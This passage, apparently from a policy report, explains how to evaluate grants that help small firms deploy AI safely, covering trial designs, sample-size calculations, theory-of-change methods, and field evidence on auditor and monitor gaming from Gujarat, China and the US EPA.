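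A fund that scores applicants and chooses by merit can compare firms just above the pass mark with firms just below it. Evaluators plot the outcome against the score, fit a line on each side, and treat any jump at the pass mark as the effect of the grant. Economists call this a *regression discontinuity*, and Dykstra and colleagues applied it to the income limit for Gavi's support. The method doesn't measure the effect on firms far from the pass mark, and it uses only a small part of the data. If the scores of 3,000 applicants were spread evenly from 0 to 100, only about 150 on each side would be within five points of the pass mark.

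The design also fails if assessors raise a favoured applicant's score from 69 to 70, or if decisions don't follow the score. Evaluators can check for raised scores in the same way as for the ambulance times. In DSIT's fund, a grants team scored the applications, but DSIT reviewed them all again and made the final choice, so a cut-off would be hard to find. There were also only 226 rejected firms to learn from.

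**Randomised encouragement.** An agency can't hold back a service that is open to everyone, such as a free advice line, but it can randomise who hears about it. Suppose it phones half of a large group of firms, chosen at random. Of the firms it phones, 30 percent use the advice, and the group's harm rate is 3.4 percent. Of the others, 10 percent use the advice, and the harm rate is 3.8 percent. The call raised use by 20 percentage points and lowered the harm rate by 0.4 points, so the advice lowered the rate by 0.4 ÷ 0.2, or 2 points, for firms that used it because of the call. This assumes that the call didn't make anyone more careful. The difference in harm rates between the groups is small because most firms ignored the call, and by the calculation below an agency would need about 34,000 firms in each group to detect it reliably.

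If nobody planned a comparison in advance, evaluators can use administrative data to match funded firms with unfunded ones of the same industry, size, region and past growth. They check that both groups were following similar trends before the program, then compare how each changed. Matching is cheap and needs nobody's cooperation, but it can only account for what is in the records. Two ten-person accountancy firms can look identical in tax data even if only one owner has ever worried about leaking a client's files.

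Measuring a program's effect on safety is harder, because national records cover firms' sales, jobs and pay but not the people their AI has harmed. Evaluators could match funded firms with nearly identical unfunded ones and still have no safety outcome to compare.

### California's randomly chosen inspections

A well-designed study can isolate a safety effect. For example, from 1996 to 2006 California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, randomly chose some workplaces in dangerous industries to inspect. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not chosen.

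Injuries fell by 9.4 percent at the inspected workplaces relative to the others (plausible range 2 to 18 percent), and the cost of injuries fell by 26 percent (8 to 51 percent). The researchers found no evidence that inspections reduced jobs or sales, or drove firms out of business.

In testimony to Congress titled *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, Levine (2012) explained why ordinary comparisons had left people arguing about inspections for decades. Inspectors often visit a workplace because of an accident or a complaint, so inspections can look harmful because inspected workplaces tend to have more injuries than others. But injuries usually fall after a bad year whether or not there is an inspection, so a before-and-after comparison can make a useless inspection look effective. *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014) warns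 that standard matching or regression methods can produce highly inaccurate results here. An AI agency that sends advisers to firms after an incident would have both problems.

The choice of data mattered as much as the random selection. Inspectors often make employers keep better injury logs, so logged injuries can rise after a visit even if actual injuries don't. After the federal safety agency fined a few large plants millions of dollars for poor records in the late 1980s, reported injury rates at very large factories more than doubled. Levine and colleagues used workers' compensation claims instead, because inspections don't change anyone's reasons for making a claim. An AI fund that teaches its firms to notice mistakes would also need an outcome measure whose reporting isn't affected by the training.

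Levine also warns in the testimony that voluntary schemes can appear to work because they select firms with good records. Members of the federal Voluntary Protection Programs have far fewer injuries than their industries' averages, but a workplace has to be below average to join and to stay. Levine imagines 100 average firms that adopt a useless safety method. Two years later, some have had fewer injuries by luck, and only those may join. The method then appears to have reduced the members' injuries. An AI safety mark open only to firms without recent incidents would produce the same illusion.

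The California study covered only single-site firms with at least ten employees, in one state and in dangerous industries. It couldn't measure whether the threat of a visit made uninspected firms more careful, a spillover that would make the true effect larger than the estimate. But *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) found much the same effect, using federal inspections that the agency had allocated partly at random among workplaces with high injury rates. Each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over five years, a fall of 9 percent. The paper also estimated that the agency could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by choosing the workplaces where inspections help most. An agency can therefore use random allocation to learn whom to help as well as whether its help works.

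### What the UK's guidance asks for

The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions*, updated in July 2025, recommends that officials plan the evaluation while they design the program. They should write a theory of change that includes risks and unintended effects, and record how things worked before the AI was in use. They should consider experiments first, turning to other comparisons if experiments are infeasible or inappropriate. They should also describe exactly what the comparison group received and check whether the effects differ between groups of people.

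The guidance recommends most of the designs above, but it covers only AI that central government uses itself, such as a tool that summarises documents for staff, or that helps to deliver public services. It would not cover a program that pays bakeries to adopt AI. One of its four invented case studies involves grants, but the AI in it checks grant applications.

The paper's optimism about experiments rests on officials being able to switch a digital tool on for some people and off for others. A grant agency can't withhold AI this way, because unfunded firms can buy the same tools themselves. But it does control who gets money, who gets it first and who gets a phone call, so it can still allocate support at random. The trial then measures what the support adds when everyone can buy AI, which is what a minister needs to know when deciding whether to renew the fund.

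### How many firms a trial needs

The harder problem for a small fund is numbers. Evaluators usually want a 5 percent risk of seeing an effect when there is none, and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect of a given size. The 80 percent is called the *power* of the trial. For two groups of equal size with harm rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of firms in each group is approximately

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

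The 7.85 comes from the chosen levels of risk and power. Detecting a fall in the harm rate from 4 to 2 percent requires *n* = 7.85 × (0.0384 + 0.0196) ÷ 0.0004, or about 1,140 firms in each group. Detecting a fall to 3 percent requires about 5,300 in each group. Halving the effect makes (*p*₁ − *p*₂)² a quarter as large, so the trial has to be more than four times as big.

These figures are optimistic because they assume that evaluators find every incident and that every funded firm uses the support. The table relaxes each assumption in turn and shows two ways to make the trial smaller.

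| What the trial has to detect | Firms in each group |
|---|---|
| Harm rate falls from 4% to 2% | 1,140 |
| Harm rate falls from 4% to 3% | 5,300 |
| 4% to 2%, but only one incident in five comes to light | 5,850 |
| 4% to 2%, but only 55% of funded firms use the support | 4,300 |
| 4% to 2%, measured over three years | 390 |
| Share of planted errors caught rises by 10 points | 63 |

If the example fund had 3,000 eligible applicants, funded 1,000 by lottery and found every incident among all 3,000, it would have almost a 90 percent chance of detecting a halving of the harm rate, but only about a 30 percent chance of detecting a fall to 3 percent. DSIT's planned trial, with 2,000 firms in each group, could also have detected a halving if it had measured harm. If DSIT had split its 553 actual applicants into two groups, its chance of detecting a halving would have been roughly 28 percent.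 A trial that small would probably detect no effect even if the support worked very well, and a critic could then cite it as evidence of failure.

Expecting the harm rate to halve is also optimistic. If the example fund's support worked about as well as a Californian inspection, it would cut the rate from 4 to about 3.6 percent, and a one-year trial would need around 41,000 firms in each group. Levine and colleagues managed with 409 because injuries are common in dangerous industries, they counted every injury rather than just whether a firm had any, and they had several years of data.

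A small fund could copy some of this by measuring for longer. Over three years, a firm with a 4 percent annual risk has about an 11.5 percent chance of at least one incident, compared with about 5.9 percent for a firm with a 2 percent risk, so 390 firms in each group are enough to detect the difference. This assumes that the effect lasts and that one year's luck doesn't carry over into the next. The results may also arrive after ministers have decided whether to renew the program, and after the firms have replaced the tools they started with.

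Funds could also pool their results. Five programs with 230 firms in each group would together reach the 1,140 that none could reach alone. Each program should run its own lottery and compare its own winners and losers before the results are combined, so that differences between regions don't distort the combined result. All five need to define incidents and look for them in the same way. Canada is well placed to do this because several regional agencies distribute money under one AI initiative.

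The cheapest option is to measure an outcome that occurs more often, such as staff catching planted errors. In the earlier example, the rate at which they do so varies by about 20 percentage points between firms, so a trial needs only 63 firms in each group to detect a 10-point improvement. Inspecting all 126 firms once at £500 a visit would cost £63,000, well under half of what DSIT set aside to evaluate its fund. DSIT's 553 applicants would have been more than enough for a trial this size.

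Such a trial would show whether the support changed how carefully people check AI, but not whether fewer people were harmed, or whether total harm fell if the grants also led firms to use AI more. To conclude that better checking led to less harm, an evaluator has to argue through the steps in the program's theory of change.

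## What can a theory of change show when there is no comparison group?

A theory of change sets out the steps from a program's activities to its final effect, and the assumption behind each step. Without a comparison group, an evaluator can still check whether each step happened and whether something else could explain it. These checks are better at showing that a program failed than that it worked. If a step never happened, the program can't have worked in the way the theory describes, but firms may take every step for reasons unrelated to the grant.

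In the early 1990s American foundations were funding projects that tried to improve services, schools and jobs in a poor neighbourhood all at once. Evaluators could not assign neighbourhoods by lottery, and local statistics changed for many reasons. Carol Weiss, in *Nothing as Practical as Good Theory* (1995), proposed that evaluators set out the assumptions behind a program and follow each one as it unfolds. Weiss's simple example is a job-training course for disadvantaged young people. They have to hear about the course, sign up, attend, learn the skills, look for work, get hired and stay in the job. A course that nobody attends and a good course in a town without vacancies both fail to get people into work, but better recruitment would help only the first.

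*Applying a Theory of Change Approach to the Evaluation of Comprehensive Community Initiatives* (Connell and Kubisch, 1998) sets out a procedure for building and testing a theory of change. Planners start from the long-term outcome and work backwards to the first activities. Their theory has to be plausible, doable and testable, and they have to agree beforehand how much change is enough. Connell and Kubisch would accept that an initiative had worked if the planners described the steps in advance, the activities happened as expected, the outcomes that followed were as large as predicted, and no obvious outside change could explain the sequence.

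They conceded that the most sceptical researchers would probably not be convinced, and argued that the comparison can be less rigorous when the change is large. AI adoption is a hard case because vendors keep changing the tools, which is an obvious outside influence, and a grant's effect on harm is probably small.

### The example fund, link by link

In the example fund's theory of change, a grant leads to a risk assessment, then to a changed deployment, then to fewer failures and fewer people harmed. A changed deployment means the firm uses an AI tool differently, for example by adding a human check or withdrawing the tool.

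| Link | Assumption | Evidence that would break it |
|---|---|---|
| Grant to risk assessment | Someone who knows the tool works out how it could hurt people | Many firms submit the same text, or the staff who use the tool have never seen the assessment |
| Risk assessment to changed deployment | The assessment finds a real problem, and the owner acts even if that costs time or sales | A year later, most firms use the same tools with the same settings and checks |
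| Changed deployment to fewer failures | The change deals with mistakes the tool really makes, and it lasts | Firms that made changes catch no more planted errors than before, and their tools make as many mistakes |
| Fewer failures to fewer people harmed | The prevented failures would have hurt someone, and AI use doesn't grow faster than the failure rate falls | Failures fall only in harmless tasks such as captioning photographs, or the total number of failures rises |

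When one link in a theory of change fails, that rules out only the route that depends on it. Weiss points out that a counselling program might work through the counsellor's advice, example or contacts, so evaluators should follow several routes at once. In the example fund, advisers' visits might also make firms safer by embarrassing managers into checking the tool. The fund's managers should write that route down at the start, because a route they first mention after the main one has failed looks like an excuse.

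The last link has the least research behind it. Weiss notes that evaluators of stop-smoking programs count the people who quit and don't measure disease, because researchers have already established that quitting improves health. Nobody has established a comparable link between the errors a lettings agent's staff catch and the number of tenants who avoid harm.

### Contribution analysis

John Mayne, who had worked for Canada's Office of the Auditor General, developed a way to argue from such a chain to a conclusion. ILAC's *Contribution Analysis* (2008), a short guide that Mayne wrote for an agricultural research initiative, has six steps. Applied to the example fund, they are:

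1. Choose a question that the evidence can answer. Without a comparison, evaluators probably can't say how much of a fall in incidents the fund caused, but they may be able to say whether it is reasonable to conclude that the fund made a difference. They also decide how confident they need to be, list the other influences, and ask whether £10,000 could plausibly matter.
2. Write the theory of change, including the risks to each assumption, and find out who disagrees with it.
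3. Collect the evidence that already exists on results, assumptions and outside influences, such as vendors' software updates.
4. Write the "contribution story", which is the argument that the fund made a difference, and look for its weak links.
5. Collect new evidence on those weak links, for example from surveys, case studies or places where advisers worked differently.
6. Revise the story, and go back to the fourth step if it is still weak.

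Mayne's conditions for inferring a contribution resemble Connell and Kubisch's, but allow other influences as long as the evaluator recognises their share. Mayne also describes a minimal version of the analysis, which stops after confirming that the program delivered its outputs. In a vaccination program, for example, evaluators can rely on earlier research showing that vaccinated children are immune. Somebody still has to check the count of vaccinations, as the Gavi payments showed.

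The UK government's guidance on evaluating AI gives a hypothetical example of contribution analysis. A department overhauls its website and two months later replaces an old chatbot with an AI one. Users become more satisfied and call the help centre less. The evaluators conclude that the new chatbot contributed, partly because satisfaction rose more after its launch than after the overhaul.

The argument is sensible, but the evidence could also fit a worse chatbot, because calls fall when people give up. The example lists more messages per conversation as a possible sign of useful answers, and too many as a sign that users are struggling, but gives no threshold. The hypothetical evaluators could therefore have interpreted a rise in messages as either good or bad.

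Real evaluations of technology programs face the same difficulty. In 2019 the UK launched a £70 million programme to bring a more secure chip design to market, according to *Digital Security by Design*, a page from UKRI, the national research funding agency. UKRI's *DSbD Final Impact Evaluation Report* (2025) answers questions agreed at the outset, largely using programme documents, project reports and interviews with people who ran the programme or led its projects. Although those people know best what happened, they also have the most reason to think the programme mattered.

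The evaluators of Canada's national AI strategy also relied on interviews and surveys when they credited the program with advances in AI ethics and safety. If the theory of change is that partnerships lead to safer practice inside firms, their evidence supports the partnerships well but gives little support for the safer practice.

### Tracing one firm's decision

*Process tracing* examines a single case in detail. Suppose a lettings agent in the example fund withdrew a chatbot that had given tenants wrong advice about their deposits. The evaluator wants to know whether the agent would have kept the chatbot without the fund. HM Treasury's *Magenta Book Annex A* (2026) describes three tests for evidence on questions like this.

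In a hoop test, the claim fails if a particular piece of evidence is missing. If the agent withdrew the chatbot before the funded test, the test can't have been the reason. If the agent withdrew it afterwards, the claim survives but is not much more likely. A smoking gun, such as an email in which the owner gives the test result as the reason, would strongly support the claim. Its absence would prove little, because few small firms write such emails. A straw in the wind, such as the owner's remark that the firm takes safety seriously, hardly matters either way.

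*Bayesian updating* puts numbers on these judgements. Suppose the evaluator starts with even odds, a probability of 0.5 that the fund mattered, and then finds a dated record of the withdrawal after the funded test. The evaluator thinks the chance of finding such a record is 0.6 if the fund mattered and 0.1 if it did not. The new probability is

(0.5 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.30 ÷ 0.35 ≈ 0.86

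If the evaluator had looked and found no record, the same reasoning would have lowered the probability to 0.31. The result depends heavily on the inputs.

| Starting probability | Chance of the record if the fund mattered | Chance if it did not | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.86 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.60 |

The 0.1 is the hardest input to estimate. The lettings agent's files could contain a very similar record even if the agent would have paid for the same test without the fund. Nearly half of the surveyed winners in DSIT's upskilling fund had already invested in AI training, and if firms are as keen on testing, the right figure may be closer to 0.4. The record would then raise the probability only to 0.60. Process tracing therefore still requires the evaluator to estimate a counterfactual in order to choose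 this number.

According to the Treasury's annex, evaluators can take the probabilities from data, computer simulations or people's judgement. They can gather judgements by seeking consensus or by combining individual estimates mathematically. *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing* explains that a probability in this method expresses how strongly someone ought to believe a claim given limited information, so using judgement is legitimate. But a panel of the fund's own staff could choose 0.05 over 0.4 without anyone noticing, and the formula would make the choice look objective. EBA (2021), a report for Sweden's aid-evaluation body, describes linking verbal levels of confidence to ranges of probability, which is sensible because no panel can tell 0.86 from 0.82.

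The evaluator could do better by searching the files of 50 unfunded firms for records of tools withdrawn after a test. Finding five such records would give some support to the estimate of 0.1.

Evaluators can also abuse the method by counting the same evidence twice. Suppose the lettings agent's manager confirms the story in an interview. Treating this as separate evidence of the same strength raises the probability to 0.97, but the interview adds very little if the manager wrote the record.

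Choosing the best cases is worse, because it can make an ineffective fund look effective. If the fund had made no difference to any of its 1,000 firms, each would still have a 0.1 chance of a record like the lettings agent's. About 100 firms would have one, and the fund could publish the best ten as case studies. Evaluators should pick the firms at random before they look at the files.

### What the UK's evaluation handbook says

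HM Treasury's *Magenta Book* (2026) is the British government's main guidance on evaluation. According to HM Treasury's *Summary of Magenta Book Updates* (2026), the May 2026 edition has substantial changes in six areas, including value for money and evaluators' use of AI, but theory-based methods are not one of them.

The Treasury considers these methods particularly suitable when evaluators can't build a good counterfactual, when several policies overlap, when a program changes as it runs, or when officials need to know whether it would work elsewhere. The methods can show whether a program had an effect in the desired direction and why, but not precisely how large the effect was. Evaluators make them rigorous by starting with a coherent theory, testing it with specific enough evidence from several independent sources, ruling out other causes, and opening the work to outside scrutiny.

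The Treasury says that all the theory-based methods it lists allow evaluators to attribute causality, but in the annex it says that contribution analysis gives a reasoned argument rather than definitive proof. The description in the annex seems right, since evaluators can rule out only the causes they have thought of.

The Treasury advises against contribution analysis when a program's delivery varies widely or officials expect different outcomes for different groups. This is a problem for a fund whose 1,000 firms include bakeries and lenders, so its evaluators should probably analyse similar firms together. The annex also describes *qualitative comparative analysis*, in which evaluators record which conditions each case meets and look for combinations associated with success. It works best with about 10 to 50 cases. For example, an evaluator could study 30 lenders and find that those that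 changed how they used their tools nearly always had both an adviser who returned and a vendor who answered questions.

An evaluation can combine theory-based methods with comparisons. If the example fund can randomise only its follow-up visits, it can test that way whether a visit leads firms to act on their risk assessments, and rely on weaker evidence for the rest of the chain.

### A diagram that fits every result

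Program staff usually help to draw the theory of change diagram, and they can make it fit any result. If reported incidents fall, they can say the advice worked. If reports rise, they can say firms have learned to notice their mistakes, and if nothing changes, they can say the benefits need more time. Each explanation is sometimes true, which makes it harder to dismiss when it is false.

Connell and Kubisch recognised this danger. They wrote that evaluators and participants are good at looking back and "constructing compelling tales" about a result, and they compared a vague theory to a Rorschach test, the inkblots in which people see what they want. Weitzman and Silver later noted in *Facing the Challenge of Evaluating a Complex, Multi-Site Initiative* that some researchers doubt whether the approach can deal with rival explanations. Rogers (2007), in *Theory-Based Evaluation*, found that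 evaluators often used program theory simplistically. The World Bank's *Quality Guidance for Contribution Analysis in Practice* acknowledges continuing uncertainty about how to judge the quality of such work.

Defenders reply that a program can set its failure conditions in advance. Weiss warned that unless a theory's creators state what they are not assuming, evaluators may be unable to tell when the evidence refutes it. *Contribution tracing* combines process tracing with Bayesian updating. Everyone involved holds a mock trial to agree on what would prove or disprove the claim, and "critical friends" argue for other explanations. The UK government also suggests "pre-mortem" sessions, in which participants imagine that the program has failed and explain why.

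The example fund's managers could write two such conditions before they pay the first grant. If fewer than 250 of the 1,000 firms have changed how they use an AI tool within a year, the managers will accept that the chain broke at the second link. If reported incidents rise but staff catch no more planted errors than before, the managers will not attribute the rise to staff getting better at noticing mistakes. The second condition is more useful because it tests a possible excuse for the rise. Staff who notice more mistakes should also catch more of the planted ones.

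This reply to the storytelling objection is convincing as long as the conditions are demanding. Canada set a target for active partnerships that its program had already passed. To avoid targets like that, someone who would be happy to see the fund fail should help choose the thresholds. Managers may also need to revise the theory as they learn, which is reasonable if they date each version and still report results against the first. But fixed conditions don't solve the problem of deadweight. If 400 firms change their tools, the fund passes its first test, even if 350 of them would have done so without a grant.

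### Choosing what to measure

The chain also helps managers choose indicators. Weiss recommends studying only indicators clearly linked to a program's activities and expected intermediate results. The Institute of Development Studies' *CDI@10* similarly describes focusing monitoring and research on the key assumptions. But agencies tend to measure the easiest link. The example fund already holds its firms' risk assessments and can easily count them, but someone has to visit a firm to see whether it changed anything.

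Suppose that 90 percent of the 1,000 firms write a risk assessment, 30 percent of those change a deployment as a result, and each change halves that firm's chance of an incident. Without the fund, the firms would cause 40 incidents a year. If the firms that make changes are typical, the fund prevents

40 × 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 5.4 incidents

If every firm wrote an assessment, the fund would prevent 6.0. If instead the share of assessments that led to a change rose from 30 to 40 percent, it would prevent 7.2. A ten-point rise in that share would therefore add three times as much prevention as a ten-point rise in the share of firms that write assessments. A manager who saw only the number of assessments would not know that most of them changed nothing.

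The easy indicator is still worth keeping because the two are more informative together. If the fund starts to reward firms for risk assessments and the number rises from 900 to 990 while changed deployments stay at 270, firms are probably writing assessments for the money. To measure changes, managers could record each firm's AI tools, settings and checks at the start, and have an inspector look again at a random sample a year later. The inspector who plants errors could do this on the same visit.

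A link can be weak because few firms get past it or because nobody knows how many do. Which link is weakest can also shift over time. If 80 percent of assessments eventually lead to a change, the fund should spend less on counting changes and more on finding out whether those changes prevent failures.

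## Which design choices make an indicator harder to game?

Whichever link in its chain the example fund measures, a firm that gains from a good number will be tempted to improve the number without improving the underlying result. The fund's managers can't remove that temptation, but they decide who takes the measurement, with what instrument and on which day, and how much money depends on it. Researchers have tested some of these choices in the field and studied others only in theory. This table ranks them by strength of evidence.

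| Design choice | How it reduces gaming | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors whom the firm neither picks nor pays, with rechecks | Auditors no longer earn more by pleasing the firm | Randomised experiment |
| Automatic measurement | Nobody types in the number | Sudden jumps in the data when Chinese cities switched over |
| Unpredictable checks | The firm has to behave well every day | Satellite images of what polluters do when checks are predictable |
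| Lower stakes | Cheating earns less | Comparisons over time, as in Chicago's schools |
| Protection for those who report incidents | Silence is no longer the safest course | Surveys of workers |
| Paired indicators, and separate ones for learning | Shifted effort shows up somewhere | Individual cases and reasoning |
| Undisclosed indicators | Firms can't concentrate on what pays | Economic theory |

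### Auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting factories to get a yearly audit, in which a private firm measures their pollution three times and reports to the state regulator. Factories originally chose and paid their auditors, as New York employers do for their hiring audits. The average fee was about 24,000 rupees, although a proper audit of a textile factory cost roughly 40,000. Some auditors apparently did not take all the readings.

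Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment with 473 factories. Working with the regulator, they put about half of the factories, chosen at random, under a new system with four parts:

- The researchers drew each factory's auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor from a central pool, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees.
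- Independent engineers returned without warning to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for soot and dust, but engineers who repeated the measurements found that 59 percent did. Across all pollutants, 29 percent of the auditors' readings falsely showed a factory within the limit, and the new system cut that share by about 80 percent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more violations at the factories under the new one. The new system therefore seems to have worked by changing the auditors' incentives rather than by attracting more honest auditors.

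Six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system, or 28 percent according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. The dirtiest factories made most of the reductions, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them. The share of readings within the limits hardly changed. Part of the gap comes from a few very dirty factories under the old system. Capping the most extreme readings shrinks the effect to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, though the researchers had good reason to think those readings were genuine.

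The sample was too small to test the four parts separately. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped on its own. Duflo and colleagues also explain that the parts depend on one another. For example, if the factory still picks its auditor, auditors known for leniency still win business, and if nobody rechecks the readings, a well-paid auditor can take a bribe on top of the fee. In 2015 the regulator began using software to assign auditors at random across the state, so that neither officials nor auditors could choose.

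The example fund could copy most of this. It could assign inspectors to firms by lottery, pay them itself, and send a second inspector to repeat a fifth of the visits. At £500 each, 100 visits and 20 repeats would cost £60,000, or 0.6 percent of the fund. But staff will have already seen the errors planted in the first test, so each repeat visit needs a new set of equal difficulty.

### Automatic monitors in China

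A machine that sends its readings straight to the funder removes the person who might alter them. Chinese cities automated their air-quality monitors on different days, so researchers could compare readings just before and just after each switch. Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem*, found that reported levels of PM10, a measure of coarse dust, rose by 35 percent immediately and stayed higher. Pollution can't have risen that much in each city on the day it switched, so the earlier figures must have been too low. Online searches for face masks and air filters also rose, presumably because residents now knew how polluted the air was.

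Officials could still distort the readings of automatic monitors, for example by spraying water near the sensors, and in Xi'an they stuffed cotton or gauze into the samplers. A monitor also measures only the air around it. HKUST's *Public Policy Bulletin* (2025) describes a study in which air within three kilometres of a monitor became 3.2 percent cleaner than air elsewhere after automation, while the change for whole cities was too small to distinguish from zero. Local governments apparently concentrated their cleanup near the monitors.

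AI tools can easily log their own use, so a fund could require firms to share a log of which decisions a person reviewed. A log is harder to falsify than a form, but it would still record useless checks, such as an employee clicking "approved" after two seconds. If the log covers only a firm's hiring tool, the firm may check that tool carefully and neglect its chatbot.

In 2016 the Chinese government tried to stop local interference by handing the monitoring stations to six private firms. The central government chose the firms and paid all their operating costs, and each firm covered cities across several provinces, which should have made it hard for officials to befriend them. Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026), in *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, found that cities began to give these firms other contracts. The chance that a city had awarded a contract to the firm running its monitors rose by 16.6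 percentage points, from a base of 12.5 percent.

After a city gave its monitoring firm such a contract, pollution fell according to the monitoring stations but not according to satellites. Cities also took less action over air pollution against factories near the stations. City leaders too old for promotion didn't give their monitoring firm more contracts, which is good evidence that hopes of promotion drove the other leaders to do so. In a back-of-the-envelope calculation, Fisman and colleagues estimate that this collusion undid 65 to 130 percent of the reform's improvement in the cities that awarded such contracts.

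Inspectors therefore need to stay independent after they are hired. The example fund should also bar them from selling advice or software to the firms they inspect, both while they work as inspectors and for a year or two afterwards. A ban could rule out some qualified inspectors, because the people who know enough to inspect AI tools often sell services for them. Fisman and colleagues speculate that a similar ban in China might have discouraged firms from bidding.

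### Pollution on days without monitoring

The US Environmental Protection Agency lets many monitoring sites measure fine dust and soot only one day in six, and for years it published the dates in advance. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used 13 years of satellite data and found that the air around these sites was 1.6 percent cleaner on monitored days, about the same as the difference between weekends and weekdays. The gap grew to over 7 percent when a county was close to breaking the federal limit. It vanished when a site closed, and there was no gap around sites that measured every day.

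Local governments may have contributed to the gap. On days when the monitors were running, they were 10 percent more likely to issue a public warning asking people to pollute less. Such warnings are legal and probably do some good that day.

The EPA's inspector general, its internal watchdog, found a similar problem at sites that measure one day in three. According to EPA OIG's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025), pollution there was about 9 percent higher when the monitors were off. About a third of the intermittent sites had worse air on unmonitored days, and 18 percent of the sites with such a gap would have failed the standard instead of meeting it if officials had counted those days. The inspectors noted that this didn't prove malicious behavior at any particular site.

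The EPA has since limited access to the schedule to the agencies and laboratories that run the monitors. This should stop factories from planning around it, but state and local agencies still know the dates and may have a reason to exploit them, because a county that fails the standard faces costly controls. Drawing the dates at random and at short notice would be safer. Measuring every day would be safer still, but the EPA estimated in 1993 that it costs about $41,000 per site each year, compared with $21,000 for less frequent measurement.

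The example fund can pick its inspection dates at random. The draw should include firms that inspectors have already visited that year, because if every firm gets exactly one visit a year, a firm inspected in March can relax until January. The draw should also include months after the project closes, or firms will wait until then to switch on a risky tool.

Firms could also avoid a check by letting their records lapse. Even the EPA's daily sites had about 4 percent more pollution when they were offline, and its inspectors thought that some agencies might be switching monitors off on bad days. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) tests for this by checking whether monitors tend to go offline on days when the local government's own forecast predicts dirty air. A fund could likewise check whether gaps in a firm's AI logs coincide with its busiest weeks.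 The fund should state in its rules from the start that a missing week counts as failed unless the firm can explain it.

### Hiding which indicator counts

Jeremy Bentham argued in 1830 that if candidates for the civil service did not know which subjects an examination would cover, they would have to study all of them. Bevan and Hood made the same argument about English hospital targets. *U.S. News*, by contrast, publishes the formula for its ranking of American law schools, and some schools have gamed it. *Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) reports that some have admitted fewer full-time students to raise their average entry scores, and created jobs for their own graduates to raise the number in work.

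Ederer and colleagues worked out when secrecy helps, using a version of the multitask model in which only the agent knows which of two tasks is easier. Suppose the example fund wants firms both to test their AI tools and to check the tools' decisions. A firm has 100 hours to spend and finds testing slightly easier. If the fund pays £5 an hour for either task, the firm earns £500 however it divides the time, so it spends all 100 hours on testing.

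Suppose the fund secretly tosses a coin to decide which of two kinds of work will earn £9 an hour and which will earn £1. A firm that spends all 100 of its hours on testing will earn either £900 or £100, while a firm that splits its hours equally will earn £500 either way. Both choices average £500, so a firm that dislikes risk will do both kinds of work, but one that doesn't mind a gamble will still do only the testing.

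Ederer and colleagues prove that a secret draw like this can beat any open formula in certain conditions, such as when the agent only slightly prefers one task, but that an open formula is better if the agent isn't very averse to risk or the funder doesn't much care about a balance between tasks. Secrecy always exposes people to risk that they would rather avoid. Small firms tend to dislike risk most, so they would respond most to a secret draw but would also be the most likely not to apply. Clist reports that payment by results already deters small providers in the UK, and that several organisations withdrew from bidding for DFID's girls' education program once they understood the payment terms.

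Strategic ambiguity is a looser kind of secrecy, in which the funder sets no formula and tells recipients that it will judge their work broadly when it next awards money. Clist thinks this could work if the funder has good judgement and both sides expect to deal with each other repeatedly. It would have little effect on a small business, such as a bakery, that wants only one grant.

The main objection to keeping the formula secret is that grantees deserve to know the rules. A firm that loses money under a secret formula can't tell whether the fund treated it fairly, and officials who can choose the formula late could favor their friends. This is a strong objection to ambiguous rules but a weaker one to a secret draw. A fund could publish every indicator that might count, the standard for each, and the odds of the draw, and hide only the result, much as students accept unseen exams because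 they know the syllabus. The draw couldn't hurt a firm that met every standard.

I would still rank secret draws last among these choices because the evidence for them is theoretical and anecdotal, and random inspection dates provide the same unpredictability at lower cost.

### Fixing a plan now and publishing it later

Secrecy seems to conflict with the British government's recent move towards openness in evaluation. In the 2026 edition of the Magenta Book, HM Treasury expects evaluators to be transparent by default and, where that is proportionate, to pre-register their work by publishing a plan before they see any results. *Guidance on using the Evaluation Registry* requires central departments to enter every evaluation from 1 April 2024 onwards in a public register, whether it is planned, under way or finished.

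Pre-registering the headline indicator guards against gaming by the agency rather than by the firms. Suppose the example fund has no effect, and its managers test 20 independent indicators at the usual 5 percent threshold. The chance that at least one looks significant is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent. Managers who choose their headline indicator after seeing the results can therefore usually report a success. A public register also makes it harder to hide an unfavorable evaluation, because people can see that it was planned.

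Secrecy and pre-registration are compatible because the agency can commit to a plan without revealing it. The simplest way is to lodge a sealed copy with an outsider, such as the national auditor, and open it when the data are in. An agency can also do this without trusting anyone, by using a hash function, a standard piece of software that turns any document into a short string of characters. The same document always gives the same string, but nobody can work backwards from the string to the document, or in practice write a different document that matches it. The steps are:

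1. Before the first grant, the managers publish the list of possible indicators, draw the ones that will count, and write the full plan, including the thresholds for success.
2. They add a long random number to the end of the plan, run it through the hash function, and publish the resulting string in the register.
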